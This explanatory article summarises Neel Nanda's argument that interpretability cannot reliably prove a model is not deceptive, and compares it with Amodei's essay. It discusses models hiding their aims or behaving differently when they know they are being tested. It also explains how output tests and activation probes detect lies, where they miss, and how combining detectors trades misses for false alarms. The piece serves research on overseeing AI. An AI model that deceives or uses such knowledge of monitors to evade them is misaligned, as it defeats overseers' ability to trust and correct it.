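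Nanda once thought interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, but now rejects that view. Nanda's objection is that people hold tests of outputs to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Models pack many features into the same activations, and the tools for separating them make errors, so even a model that wasn't trying to hide anything would be hard to read with confidence. Proving that a model isn't deceptive is harder still, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule deception out.

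One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they try to explain.

Nanda is also more optimistic than Amodei about tests of outputs. Researchers can ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, edit its written reasoning so that it concludes it is not being tested, or set up situations that tempt it to reveal its aims. A commenter objected that these methods may look better in research than in practice, because companies work hard to train their products to sound friendly and trustworthy, which could make a model's words less informative than its activations. Nanda agreed in principle but thought some of the methods could work anyway.

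Despite these problems, Nanda does not recommend giving up on interpretability. Even an unreliable detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose two detectors each miss 27% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 7.3% of lies escape both, but if they miss the same lies, the second adds nothing. An activation probe and a model that reads transcripts use different evidence, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of two probes. However, the pair would also raise more false alarms than either alone. If each has a false alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is nearly 2%.

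Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they first appear to, because Amodei mainly argues why overseers need to see inside a model, while Nanda mainly discusses how sure they can be of what they find. Nanda notes that the strongest version of the opposing view, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, goes further than Amodei's essay.

Their research teams have moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's group at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems where they can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says this change was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would put more of its effort into safety work that could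 prove useful within 6 to 18 months.

Nanda's pessimistic forecast is about research by people, with an exception for research by AI systems. Large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research could find methods that nobody can now foresee, or inspect far more of a model than human researchers have time for. Overseers would then have to decide how far to trust those systems.
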